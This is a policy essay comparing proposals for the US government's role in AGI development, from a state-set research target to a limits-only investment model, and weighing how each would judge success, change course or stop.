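Proposals for the state's role in AI differ in how much of this choice they give officials. Sebastien Laye, in the Washington Examiner, wants the government to set the target. Chessen and Martell want a broad national program, and Harris and Harris examine how a more closely guarded one might work. RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy, summarized in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), would pay for options and set no end point. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) would leave goals to companies and have governments set limits.

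| Proposal | Who judges success | If the goal proves wrong | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state writes the target (Laye) | The government, using its own tests | No stated way to change it | Reaching the target |
| A broad national program (Chessen and Martell) | Not specified | Other technical approaches, but the same goals | No stated condition |
| A guarded national project (Harris and Harris) | Officials, on security and control | Narrower tools, or no superintelligence | A judgment that nobody could control the result |
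| Options with no end point (RAND) | Future decision-makers | A switch to another strategy | No fixed condition, though a moratorium is one option |
| Limits only (Bostrom) | Customers and investors, with the government judging safety | Companies change their products | A government order to halt |

#### The state writes the target

Laye's target, AIR-10, is an AI that does ten years of AI research in one year. Besides defining and testing it, the government would fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and startups, coordinate computing power and protect the work from spies. The government would therefore be choosing one product out of many. Laye expects such a system to lead quickly to AI that is good at everything else, in which case the choice would hardly matter. If it did not, taxpayers would have paid for an AI that is very good at AI research but not at everything else.

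The plan's money for public laboratories and startups would reach few of the leading researchers. Laye observes that nearly all the leading research teams trace their origins to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and that most of the best-known researchers have moved to a few private companies.

More seriously, the target ability is also a sign of danger, and one of Anthropic's safety thresholds covers it. A program aimed at that ability needs a rule for when to slow down, but Laye's has only a criterion for success.

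#### The state runs or supervises a national project

Chessen and Martell reject a single target because they expect AGI to resemble a general-purpose technology, useful in countless fields, so leading in one use would not be enough. They want AGI to be trustworthy, reflect American values, benefit Americans broadly and strengthen national and economic security. Their program would pay for more electricity, data on how experts solve problems, and offices that help small businesses adopt AI, much as agricultural extension offices help farmers. It would also fund alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in case China found a better one. Funding alternatives would protect against backing the wrong method but not against choosing the wrong goals.

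They take Apollo as their model mainly for its openness and its wide benefits to society, but their proposal has no goal equivalent to landing on the Moon. Some of the uses they list would be easy to test. Schools could test an AI tutor, for example, by randomly assigning classes to use it and comparing what the pupils learned. The state would then be deciding what got built, but that is a normal choice for it to make because it already runs most schools and would be the customer.

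A test for "American values" would be much more troubling. Officials would have to decide which political views a model should express, and the winners of the next election could decide differently. Harris and Harris consider measures tied to political goals even worse than commercial ones.

In a year-long investigation, Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists. Most of the energy, defense and security experts they spoke to, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore limit a government department to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control and the chain of command, and leave the technical work to the AI companies.

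They would divide the costs in a similar way. They expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20 percent of the federal government's discretionary spending, so they doubted that Congress could pay for everything. Investors would keep funding more capable models in return for a share of the profits. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. This puts public money where it would add the most, and protection against theft is much easier to specify in a contract than general intelligence.

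Even so, the supervisors would choose some of what got built. Harris and Harris would have the project develop the "narrowest possible tools" that could give the United States a lasting advantage until the supervisors were confident of controlling a broad superintelligence. They also want to keep the option of not building superintelligence at all, but they do not say what measurement would lead officials to choose that option.

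*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes more detailed safeguards for a project under direct government control, without taking a position on whether there should be one. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or refuse the training of new models. At set checkpoints, staff would have to show that it was safe to continue, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. The project would first have to work out what levels of dangerous abilities required a pause, then report such abilities well before they reached those levels, to leave some time to act.

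The state would also fund, run and judge the project. The FDA came under pressure to approve a vaccine early even though it had not developed any of the candidates. A board inside a project meant to beat China to AGI would probably face stronger pressure, with fewer outsiders able to see it.

#### The state pays for options

RAND bases its strategy on how little anyone knows about the path to superintelligence. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists the main uncertainties it identifies, including how soon AI's dangers will outweigh its benefits, whether countries can cooperate to restrain it, and whether one country can gain a decisive lead. The right policy depends on the answers, so RAND would prepare the United States to follow any of several policies, including dominance, joint development with China, and a verified worldwide halt. The strategy would fund safety research, ways to monitor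 computing power and verify agreements, and emergency plans.

Other RAND papers from 2026 also move away from a single target. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), including Chessen, want a global security architecture stable enough for people to build a good human-AI ecosystem. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose preventing conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* disputes that the competition with China has a finish line and describes it as a marathon to spread AI through society.

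Many of these options could have a good test of their own. To test a tool for verifying an agreement, officials could secretly start a prohibited training run in one of 20 data centers and see whether inspectors found it. Such a test would not specify how to design the tool or what kind of model to build.

The strategy as a whole is harder to judge. Suppose a $5 billion verification system would prevent $100 billion of harm if the danger turned out to be close. It is worth buying if the danger has more than a 5 percent chance of being close. At 10 percent it is a good purchase, but there is a 90 percent chance that nobody will need it, and an auditor may then call it a waste. Regular drills would at least show whether the system worked.

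A program without an end point is also hard to stop. If its purpose is to preserve options, there is nearly always another one to preserve, so in practice Congress would have to end it by refusing to fund it. Clark complains that the country is instead spending on speed and neglecting safety.

#### The state sets only limits

Bostrom's model is closest to the present arrangement. One or more companies would develop AGI and decide what to make, who to sell it to and what to charge. People and governments around the world could buy shares. The host government could block unsafe products, or stop companies from developing more advanced models until they met safety and security standards. Bostrom argues that this model needs far less public money than a national project and spreads power more widely, since an American project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population from ownership.

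No official would have to define AGI. A company that built the wrong thing would lose customers, and if there were several companies, another might have chosen better. That is an advantage over a national target, which officials may defend long after it has stopped making sense. But customers can judge only what they experience, and they would not notice a theft or a small chance of catastrophe.

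Limits can influence design too. If officials had to be able to follow a model's written reasoning, companies could not use designs that do most of their reasoning without words. But that rule would still leave many other designs available, whereas a prize for a single target gives every company a reason to pursue it.

The model has two weaknesses as a way of keeping the state out of product decisions. First, Bostrom leaves the details of the safety rules to others, so the safety limits depend on standards that do not yet exist. Second, Bostrom expects ordinary rule-making to be too slow and suggests closer ties, such as regular meetings with a government task force or officials working inside the company. Officials sent to enforce limits could easily start to suggest goals.

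In one version, the government would help a single company with subsidies and rules that held back its rivals. The government would then have picked the winner, and no rival would be left to show that it had picked badly. The version with several companies avoids this, but it gives the government little to buy, so it would hardly speed anything up.

### Does fast progress make an official test unnecessary?

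Frontier AI has advanced very quickly without an official test, and companies decide what to build by watching their customers, their rivals and their own measurements. The objection that companies do not need the government to define success is right about speed. The Manhattan Project also succeeded without a full specification.

But a government that paid for faster progress would also want to know whether its money made a difference. Suppose it spends $20 billion and a much better model appears eleven months later. The money sped up development by a month if companies would otherwise have taken twelve months, but had no effect if they would have taken eleven anyway. Officials couldn't tell which had happened from the release date alone, and forecasts of AI progress have been too inaccurate to show how long companies would have taken without the money.

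An agency that gives small grants could get around this if it had thousands of good applications, by choosing among them by lottery and later comparing the winners with the losers. It could not do that with frontier developers, because there are too few. If it funded two of four companies at random and the money made no difference, those two would still finish first and second one time in six.

Speed may also fail to produce the outcome the government wanted. Harris and Harris argue that without strong security, faster American progress would help China at least as much as the United States, because Chinese spies could steal the results. If they are right, a program could double the pace of development and pass every test of its models' abilities without giving the United States any lead.
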